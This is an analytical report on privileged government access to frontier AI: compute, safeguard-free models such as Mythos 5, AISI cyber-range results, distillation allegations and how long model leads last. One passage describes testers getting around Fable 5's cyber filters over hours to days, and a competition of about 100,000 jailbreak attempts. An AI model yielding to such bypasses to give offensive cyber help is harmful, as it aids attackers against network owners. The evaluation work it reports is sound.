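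Researchers can also rent chips from cloud companies, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand is often too expensive for a university, even for a short time, so academics study smaller models. They cite a finding that academic institutions' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Companies therefore supply much of the equipment that outsiders would use to check the companies' claims.

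### What 5% of a developer's computing power can do

Suppose a developer has a million chips and gives the weights of its best model to an agency that has 50,000 chips of the same kind. If each copy of the model needs eight chips to run, the developer could run 125,000 copies by using all its chips for this. The agency could run 6,250, which is 5% as many because it has 5% as many chips.

In practice the agency may do better than that, because the developer has to serve its customers and train its next model, while the agency can use all its chips for its own problems. If the developer reserves 5% of its chips for its own staff to use the model, the two organisations have the same number of copies working for them.

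Training is less forgiving, because a model isn't much use until the developer has done most of the work of making it. Suppose the final training run took 200,000 of the developer's chips for 90 days, or 18 million chip-days. The agency would need all its chips for 360 days to repeat it, and it could run no copies of anything in the meantime. In general, if a run took the developer *T* days on a fraction *f* of its chips, an agency with a fraction *s* as many chips needs

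*T* × *f* / *s* days.

Here that is 90 × 0.20 / 0.05 = 360. By then the developer would probably have a newer model.

By the same formula, 5% would be enough for the agency to finish the final run in the same 90 days if the run had needed only 5% of the developer's chips. Runs that small are quite possible. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company machines had about ten times the performance the largest training runs required, and by 2025 a big developer had much more than one such machine.

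The agency couldn't match the developer mainly because of the research that comes before the final training run. Developers try out many designs, data mixtures and training methods, and Epoch AI estimates that such experiments took most of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. If our developer used half its million chips for research and development for a year, the agency would need ten years to do the same amount of work. It could skip most of this work if it had the developer's methods, data and some of its engineers. Without them, it couldn't train an equal model by the same date, but it could do so later, once the computing power needed to reach that level had fallen.

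Extra chips for running a model are useful straight away, even if a state has them for only a week. In a crisis, it could borrow some and within days have thousands more copies of the model searching for flaws in an enemy's network. Chips for training have to stay in place for months and need skilled people to use them. An agency with 5% of a developer's computing power would also find it hard to keep that share. If the developer quadruples its computing power in a year, as OpenAI did twice, an agency that buys nothing drops to 1.25%.

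### How a state could get more

The simplest way for a state to get computing power is to **buy or rent** it. Five per cent of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is $2.5 billion, which a large state can afford. Delivery is a bigger problem than price, since many chips are already promised to other customers and secret work needs secure buildings. A state can also pay for earlier access to a model. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) proposes that the Pentagon compensate developers for the revenue they lose while it has exclusive use of a new model. The Pentagon would still need chips to run the model.

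The US government could also **order companies to put it first**. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders, though the government still has to pay. The Pentagon threatened to use the act to get a model from Anthropic, but the act seems easier to apply to chips. A cloud company already rents out its chips, so an order would only change which customers come first, whereas Anthropic would have had to supply something it had refused to sell. A large order for chips would still push out other customers, possibly including a developer in the middle of a training run. Congress also has to renew the act's main powers from time to time.

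**Nationalisation** would go furthest. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War, so a president would probably need a new law to take over an AI company. The owners would be entitled to compensation, which would be enormous at current valuations. Taking over OpenAI or Anthropic would give the government the weights and the research but very few chips, because both companies rent theirs. Seizing the cloud companies' data centres would provide the chips but not the researchers, who could resign in either case.

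In a **joint project**, a government and a company share a machine. Lux is a small example, and the Genesis Mission as a whole had secured $2.5 billion in computing and technology from its partners by November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The government gets the machine sooner and more cheaply, but has to give up some use of it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a far larger project in which the United States, its allies and the companies would together train frontier models at heavily guarded sites. He argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to a few companies or one state, and that members would join to get access to chips.

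He argues, in part, that training will soon cost more than almost any company can pay. The leading American developers have so far been able to pay, so they have less reason to join than he expected. America's allies have more reason to join. In Pilz and colleagues' data for March 2025, all the AI supercomputers in the European Union together had about a seventeenth of the performance of those in the United States.

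### Are governments the weaker party?

Measured by ownership, companies hold most of the chips, and their share has been growing. No public machine in the table has nearly as much computing power as the fleet of even the smallest developer. A government that depends on companies for its models also depends on them for its computers. It can't easily check what companies tell it, because they know how much computing power exists and how it is being used, and officials often don't.

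But the US government doesn't have to own chips to use them. About three-quarters of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' data is located in the United States, where US courts and government orders apply. The government can outbid most customers, and in an emergency it may be able to get priority over them. It can quickly get the computing power to run an existing model, provided that it has the weights or the developer cooperates. It can't requisition several years of experiments or a research team's willingness to work. So for the United States, the claim is fairly convincing about building frontier models but much less convincing about using them.

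Most other governments are weaker on both counts. They could seize a foreign company's data centre on their own soil, but the weights might be stored elsewhere, and the next generation of chips would still have to come from abroad. China's position is harder to judge. It had about 15% of the performance in the same data, but Chinese owners no longer enter their machines in the Top500 as freely as they once did. Most of China's AI companies are within its government's reach, though the number of their chips that the state already uses is as unclear as the number on America's classified networks.

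## How much more can an unrestricted or custom-trained model do?

Extra chips let an organisation run more copies of a model, while lifting the model's safeguards or training it further changes what each copy can do. Anthropic has published scores for the same model under two sets of safeguards, so outsiders can estimate how much the safeguards limit the model. The effect of custom training for security agencies is much harder to judge because the agencies' data and most of their results are secret.

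### One model, two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, so apart from chance, any difference in their scores comes from their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the tests run on both models before release, describes Fable's extra filters for requests about cyber attacks, dangerous biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier model development. When a filter flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Companies that connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they have asked for the same fallback.

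Mythos 5 still has some restrictions. It gave a harmless response to harmful requests across 16 policy areas 97.1% of the time, compared with 96.9% for Fable. Anthropic also keeps a version with its trained refusals removed, which it uses for some safety tests.

The table compares the two models on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. Anthropic did not report cyber scores for Fable. Those tests triggered the filters so consistently that the company treats Fable's cyber ability as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. The starred figures are therefore Opus 4.8's scores.

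| Benchmark and task | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified: operating a computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro: repairing large software projects | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: technical work by typed command | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| CyberGym: reproducing known software flaws | 83.8% | 78.1%* | 5.7 |
| ExploitBench: share of the stages towards a working attack | 78% | 40%* | 38 |
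| Firefox 147: complete attacks on known browser flaws | 88.4% | 8.8%* | 79.6 |

Mythos customers gain almost nothing for ordinary computer use and software repair. In cyber security, the gap varies widely by task. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a flaw that someone has described to it, but it rarely turns a browser flaw into a complete attack.

Opus 4.8's scores may also overstate what a Fable user can get. In another Anthropic test, an automated attacker tried to make several models complete fairly simple cyber tasks. It succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards, but on only 5% with Fable. The two results should have been closer if Opus 4.8 had answered every request that Fable's filters caught. The most likely explanation is that the test counted blocked requests as failures.

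### The cost to ordinary users

Fable's filters fired in 20.9% of Terminal-Bench trials, even though the benchmark isn't a test of hacking, and Opus 4.8 then finished those trials. If Fable did as well as Mythos in the other trials, the filters lowered the score on the interrupted ones by about 18 points. Everyday use probably triggers the filters less often. The blogger thezvi's rough personal estimate, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, is about 5% of a user's normal queries.

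Anthropic has since relaxed some of the filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, explains that anyone may now use Fable to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The filters still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code and attackers often don't. Fable 5.1 also blocks far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 did. Mythos 5.1 still scores higher than Fable 5.1 on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, at 60.9% compared with 55.8%.

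The access gap is wide for most people but somewhat narrower for experts with time to spare, who may be able to get around some of the safeguards. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive cyber work. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 produced two successes on individual tasks and no method that worked on most tasks.

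### Biology and AI development

Anthropic has released less evidence about how much more a model can do without the biology safeguards. Mythos 5 solved 46.1% of a set of biological data problems that human experts had failed to solve, and Opus 4.8 solved 40.0%. Fable would score the full six or so points below Mythos 5 only if its filters fired on every problem, and Anthropic does not report how often they fired.

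In another exercise, six teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. Every team used Mythos 5, so the exercise doesn't show how well the same people would have done with Fable or Opus 4.8.

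A trial on chemical risks compared seven chemists who used an early version of the model without its trained refusals with three who had only the internet. The chemists with the model did significantly better. Because the comparison group had no model, the trial doesn't measure how much an unrestricted model adds over Fable, which the public has. Anthropic also found that the model made errors in arithmetic and offered few original ideas, and that users needed expertise to get the most from it.

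The card doesn't compare scores for frontier model development with the filters on and off, so rival developers can't tell from it how much help they are missing.

### The AI Security Institute's network tests

AISI provides the main independent evidence on Mythos's cyber abilities. It builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and directs a model to attack them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. Finishing it takes 32 linked steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

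Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 was on general sale, so this is a rare direct comparison between a restricted model and a public one. But with only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

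Mythos 5, a newer restricted model, also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, but it did worse than Mythos Preview on a range that simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview had finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 failed to finish it.

Real networks are harder to attack than these ranges, which are small and have no one defending them. In the ranges, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network and a goal that someone else has chosen. AISI has since built a range called Doing Life, which has basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine. By June, the furthest any model had got was step 21 of 23. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but that it could not tell from the tests whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones.

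The tests may also understate what a well-funded user could achieve. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. An agency with plenty of chips could let the model work longer or make hundreds of attempts.

### Did Mythos break into classified systems "in hours"?

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most dramatic claim about a government's use of an unrestricted model. At a hearing on 11 June 2026, he said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him about Mythos. Warner said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours".

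A US official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). Intelligence agencies had run Mythos against their own networks in a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks itself to find its weaknesses, and the model identified flaws within hours. The official did not say that Mythos had also used those flaws to break in within hours, and nobody has claimed that an outsider broke into a real system.

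Finding a flaw is often much easier than exploiting it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 looked for flaws in widely used open-source software from about 830 starting points. It caused at least a crash from 80% of them, but gained full control of the program's behaviour from only 13, or less than 2%. A model could therefore find flaws in almost every classified system and still be unable to break into most of them.

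The official's account doesn't prove Warner wrong, because testers in a red-team exercise may well go on to exploit what they find. But Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, and the correction comes from one unnamed official. Neither account gives the number of systems, the seriousness of the flaws or the model's initial access. Neither compares Mythos with the agencies' human testers or with a public model. The exercise is reasonable evidence that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in important networks, but it doesn't show how much the agencies gained from having Mythos instead of a model anyone can buy.

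Warner himself mentioned the exercise to argue that developers should have to submit frontier models for testing before release.

### What training on secret data could add

A general model's training data includes little or nothing that security agencies write for internal use. Further training could teach the model their report formats, abbreviations and code names, and how much weight analysts give to different kinds of source. The biggest gains might come on tasks with no public examples, such as recognising a particular submarine in a navy's sonar recordings.

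Some of this doesn't require training. A model can use a list of abbreviations included in the request, and it can copy a report's format from a few examples. Training is more useful for a skill that takes thousands of examples to learn, because that many won't fit in a single request.

Anthropic's tests contain some evidence that giving a model relevant material can improve its results without retraining. Several Claude models had to design and assess RNA sequences using a small set of measurements. When they also received eight graded reports of earlier attempts, the most recent models improved on almost every measure. They also had 24 hours instead of two, so the reports may not account for all of the improvement.

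Evidence that custom training improves a model is weaker. Anthropic, which sells Claude Gov, gave no scores to support its claims about the model. An agency may have measured the improvement and kept the result secret.

### Can a general model beat a specialist?

A specialised model's advantage can disappear when general models improve. That happened in the virus-shell test, for which Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics used 1,000 unpublished sequences from a harmless type of virus that doctors use in gene therapy. They compared Claude models with ESM-2, a specialised protein model that Meta released in 2022. Even when relying only on their own reasoning, all Claude models from Sonnet 4.6 onwards were better than ESM-2 at predicting which shells would assemble.

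In another part of the test, the Claude models could train their own protein model on public data, some of which came from a related virus. Several of them, including Opus 4.8, then did worse than they had by reasoning alone, while Mythos 5 did about as well as before. An agency could have a similar problem if it trained a model on an archive about an enemy's old equipment and wanted to know about the new equipment.

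But ESM-2 is now an old model to compare against, and Anthropic applied it in a simple way. More importantly, Meta trained it on public data. A model trained on Dyno's own measurements of similar viruses might have beaten all the others, and an agency with secret data could likewise train a model on data that nobody else has. The result shows that specialisation alone doesn't guarantee a lead, but it doesn't show how much a model gains from such data.

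Cyber skills may not need specialised training either. Anthropic thinks any cyber ability in its Sonnet 5 model probably comes from the model's general abilities, not from targeted training.

### The costs of custom training

A custom-trained model can quickly fall behind newer ones, especially on a classified network, where every new version needs approval. If the old version had extra training on secret data, someone has to repeat that training on the new one and check the result again.

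How much an agency loses by keeping an older model depends on how fast general models improve. On the newer version of Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 45% in Anthropic's tests, and Mythos 5.1, released 12 weeks later, scored 61%. To keep up on similar work, an agency that stayed with Mythos 5 would need to gain 16 points from its own training. For a task that depends entirely on secret data, the newer general model might be no better, and the agency would lose little by keeping the older one.

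Training a model on an intelligence agency's secrets creates a different problem, because agencies divide their secrets into compartments and let people see only what their job requires. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and has no reason to read reports from secret agents in China. If the agency trained one model on both its Iraq reports and the reports from China, the analyst might get the agents' names just by asking. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, describes the risk as "Feed it enough, it knows too much," but a model that learns too little can't do its job.

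The agency could train a separate model for each set of permissions, but *n* compartments have 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, so ten compartments could mean 1,023 models. Few agencies would need every combination, but even a few dozen models would be expensive to train, test and update. The agency could instead limit a single model to people with access to everything in its training data, but that would exclude most of the staff it was meant to help.

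Many agencies avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the model's weights. Their software searches the documents that the user is allowed to read and gives the relevant passages to an ordinary commercial model, which uses them to write an answer. The agency can update the documents at any time and replace the model without repeating any training. The model still can't learn a new skill from the documents, and its answer will be worse if the search misses a relevant document. Several of the people who recommend this approach to German founded or run companies that sell it, though the objection to mixing secrets in one model doesn't depend on their claims.

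An agency could also combine the two methods. Staff could remove the real names and facts from documents, train a model on what remains to teach it formats and jargon, and keep the secrets in the library.

### Which privileges have a measured effect?

Lifting cyber safeguards brings the clearest measured benefit, which is largest for writing complete attacks and can easily outweigh a few months of general progress. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 from June produced a complete attack in 88.4% of trials. For such work, Fable 5.1 from September still falls back to Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 8.8%. But on the newer Terminal-Bench, Fable 5.1 scores about 11 points higher than Mythos 5 despite its safeguards, so an agency with an old unrestricted model would want the latest public one for much of its other work.

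These figures come mostly from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its best model is powerful and that its safeguards work. AISI's tests support the claim that Mythos is unusually capable, but they don't measure the effect of its safeguards on network attacks. In biology, Mythos 5 has a measured lead over Opus 4.8, but the size of its lead over Fable is uncertain.

Custom training on secret data plausibly helps, especially for tasks with no public data, but the evidence is still limited to arguments and suppliers' descriptions. The same is true of claims about how much an unrestricted model helps an agency in real operations. The exercise on classified networks comes closest to an answer, but the agencies involved have published no results.

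## How long does a lead over everyone else last?

Whoever has a better model keeps the advantage only until others can do the same work. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models about four to seven months behind the best closed models on sale. A developer's own lead is longer because the developer has each model for some time before selling it.

### How a capability spreads

The most direct way for a rival to catch up is to train its own model, which the richest developers can do quickly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November with 153.5, and 23 days later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7. The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact order is uncertain, but no company was far ahead for long.

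Poorer rivals have to wait for training to get cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020. Pilz and colleagues note that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that. Rivals can also use methods that others publish, though the leading developers now publish much less. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread when researchers change employers, somebody leaks them or a rival has the same idea.

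Copying a finished model can be much faster than developing one. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the finished model's answers, which it can collect as a customer. A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model at once. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone can get them, although running the model may still take a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips.

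A state can try several routes to catching up at once. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats the routes as independent, each with a constant chance of success over time, so their rates add up. Suppose a state expects to need two years to train an equal model, one year to distil one from copied answers and three years to steal one. Its combined rate is 1/2 + 1 + 1/3, or 1.83 successes a year, so on average the first success comes after about six and a half months. In reality the routes are connected. For instance, a company that already trains good models can make better use of copied answers.

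### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built a platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and said distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

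The dates limit how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and for part of that time Anthropic withdrew Fable from all customers. Five weeks is probably too short to build such a large model from another model's answers, but it could be enough for the last stage of training, where a fairly small number of good examples can help a lot.

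The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weak results on cyber attacks fit the allegation. Fable's filters block most requests to write attacks, so its answers would contain few examples to copy. But a developer that copied nothing and put little effort into cyber skills would get similar results.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and measured the time since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better. This test favors open-weight models, because one can count as level even if its score is lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the lag grew to six months.

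For example, OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, scores 147.3. An open-weight model that Alibaba released in July scores 145.8, which might count as level under the generous test. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2. The lag is three months if Alibaba's model counts, and nine months if Kimi K2.5 is the first to match o3.

Epoch AI also found that open-weight models were 8 points behind on average. Its later analysis found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap is a lag of about seven months, which fits the stricter test better.

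AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

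CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives similar results. It rates the model as equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis, found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's latest figure for open-weight models' cyber lag is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's overall estimate rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In October 2026, its *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

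The lag also varies greatly between tasks. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a program that users see) when Fable 5 was only five weeks old.

Kimi K3 did much worse at attacking software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish, in April. Kimi K3 therefore caught up in about three months if one success is enough, but it had not caught up if an attacker needs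 a model that usually succeeds.

### Why the real lag may be longer

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. In CAISI's evaluation, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

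Some public tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview all scored between 90% and 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A reader who saw only those scores would think GLM-5.2 had caught up.

These estimates also describe gaps that have already closed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks after four months, but that doesn't mean an open-weight model will match Mythos 5 as quickly. AISI warns against using its figure to predict when others will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI has seen.

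AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, though a determined attacker would. This probably makes the lag look longer than it is. Many users also don't need a model as capable as the newest one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

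### How long would catching up take without copying?

In Pilz and colleagues' model, better chips and algorithms let more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and let the leader reach higher performance on its own budget (the performance effect). The earlier formula for a follower's delay left out growth in the follower's budget, which can shorten the delay considerably.

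Suppose a follower spends 1/*k* as much as the leader. Each year, efficiency improves by a factor *e* (here just a label, not the mathematical constant) and the follower's budget grows by a factor *g*. After *t* years, the follower's budget buys as much as (*e* × *g*)<sup>*t*</sup> / *k* times the leader's original budget did at the start. The follower reaches the leader's original level when this equals 1, so

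lag in years = ln *k* / ln(*e* × *g*).

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget lags by ln 100 / ln 3, or 4.2 years, if efficiency triples each year and the follower's budget stays the same. If its budget instead grows fivefold each year, the lag is ln 100 / ln 15, or 1.7 years. The table gives the lag for other budgets, with *e* = 3.

| Follower's starting budget | Budget stays the same | Budget doubles each year | Budget grows fivefold each year |
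|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of the leader's | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 1/10 of the leader's | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 1/100 of the leader's | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |

The calculation assumes that both developers benefit equally from better methods, that neither runs short of data, and that the follower uses only models it trains itself. It also assumes that *e* and *g* stay constant.

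Epoch's estimates of training compute provide a rough check on *e*. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, took less than a sixth as many and scores higher on the ECI. If DeepSeek did this without copying, algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. Cheaper chips don't affect this figure, because it is based on operations rather than dollars.

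### Followers have caught up faster than the formula predicts

GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to an Epoch estimate that Epoch labels speculative. Moonshot's best model at the time, Kimi K2, had taken 3.0 × 10²⁴, so *k* was 22. Judging by Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's training compute then grew about 3.3-fold a year. With *e* = 3, the formula gives a lag of 16 months.

In fact, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on the ECI after eight and a half months. Efficiency would have had to improve about 25-fold a year for Moonshot to do this through training alone. The estimate for GPT-5 could be far too high, but even if the true figure were half as large, the formula would still give a lag of about a year.

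Copying could explain much of the difference. A follower can train on a stronger model's answers and skip many of the experiments the leader had to run. Published methods have a similar effect, and even a rival's product helps, because it shows that an approach works.

Other explanations are possible, though. Training compute is an unreliable guide to performance. By another speculative estimate, training xAI's Grok 4 took 86 times as many operations as training Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher six and a half months later. Some developers may use their computing power badly, and some of the followers' progress may reflect better preparation for public tests. The short lag makes copying plausible but doesn't prove that Moonshot or anyone else did it.

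### How long do developers have a model to themselves?

Few developers disclose when they start using a model internally. The case with the clearest dates is OpenAI's o3, which Epoch lists as announced on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. OpenAI must have had a working version before the announcement, so its head start was probably more than four months, unless it substantially improved the model between announcement and release.

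OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other preparation for GPT-4, which suggests a similar or somewhat longer head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and released Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, about two months later. Mythos Preview's lead in cyber ability may have been even shorter, because GPT-5.5, which can also finish The Last Ones, went on general sale in April too.

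The lead lasted roughly two to six months in these cases. These cases may not be typical, since developers choose which dates to publish and may never disclose a model they decide not to sell.

A developer's full lead over users of open-weight models is the time it has a model before release plus the time open-weight models take to catch up afterward. For o3, 13 months passed between OpenAI's announcement of the model and Moonshot's release of Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's lead over Moonshot was shorter, because Moonshot also had its own model before the public did. The US government's early access under Executive Order 14409, at up to 30 days, is brief by comparison.

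### A capability can spread while the lead remains

The public eventually gets almost any given capability that developers know how to build. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 took more than a year to match GPT-4. According to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of the best models within a year.

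Dangerous skills also spread. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The task was easier because the model started from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. Still, anyone could now do this with an open-weight model.

The leader can still stay ahead, because efficiency gains that everyone shares don't change the ratio between the two budgets. If both budgets grow at the same rate, the follower stays the same number of months behind. If the leader's budget grows faster, the lag increases. Suppose the leader starts with 100 times the follower's budget, and the leader's budget grows fivefold each year while the follower's triples. After two years, the leader's budget is 278 times the follower's, and the lag has grown from 2.1 to 2.6 years.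 AI that speeds up the leader's own research could also increase the lag.

A temporary lead is enough for a job that can be finished, such as the power-grid repairs described earlier, if the lead lasts until the work is done. An intelligence agency that competes with a rival agency every day benefits from staying ahead, even if the rival gets each model a few months later.

### What could make leads last longer?

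**Secrecy** forces followers to discover methods for themselves. Developers already publish far less than they did in 2019, but this seems to have had limited effect so far. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, though DeepSeek didn't fully catch up. Keeping the whole model secret would be more effective, since rivals couldn't train their own models on its outputs or learn from using it, but the developer would give up the revenue from selling it.

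**Chip controls** restrict a follower's computing power. In the formula, a follower that starts with a hundredth of the leader's budget is 1.7 years behind if its budget grows fivefold a year. If controls hold that growth to twofold a year, the lag is 2.6 years. Epoch's estimates suggest that Chinese developers train with much less computing power than OpenAI, yet their models have stayed within months of the frontier. *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable* (Park, 2026) reports that Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand to get around the controls. Even if that is true, the controls may still have made Moonshot's work slower and more expensive.

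**Better security** could make copying harder. Developers can look for suspicious accounts to limit distillation, and they can guard the weights against theft. Distillation seems difficult to limit, since Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges by the time it announced its findings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US government might also sanction foreign models built on stolen technology, Quartz (2026) reported. No one has yet measured well how much any of this lengthens the lag. Theft is particularly hard to measure because a government that stole a model would probably use it in secret, so benchmark comparisons would not include it.

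**Fewer open releases** would make the public wait longer. Epoch's data contains some signs of this. Meta released the weights of its earlier Llama models but offered Muse Spark, from April 2026, only as a service. Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, although it publishes the weights of other models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still release strong open-weight models, so how far the public lags now depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. If they stopped, users who need their own copy of a model could fall much further behind. The Chinese government might not fall behind, because it could still ask those companies for access.

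## How long did earlier secret technological leads last?

The best open-weight AI models trail the leaders by months, but some earlier secret leads lasted for decades.

### Cryptography

In the early 1970s an IBM team designed a cipher for messages from cash machines, which the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). By 1974 the team knew a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and it built DES to resist the attack. Coppersmith, one of the designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team kept the attack secret after discussions with the NSA, because publication would have weakened an American advantage over other countries.

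The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES repeatedly combines parts of the message with parts of the secret key, *k*, by an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕. When the attacker compares two messages, *a* and *b*, the key cancels out:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

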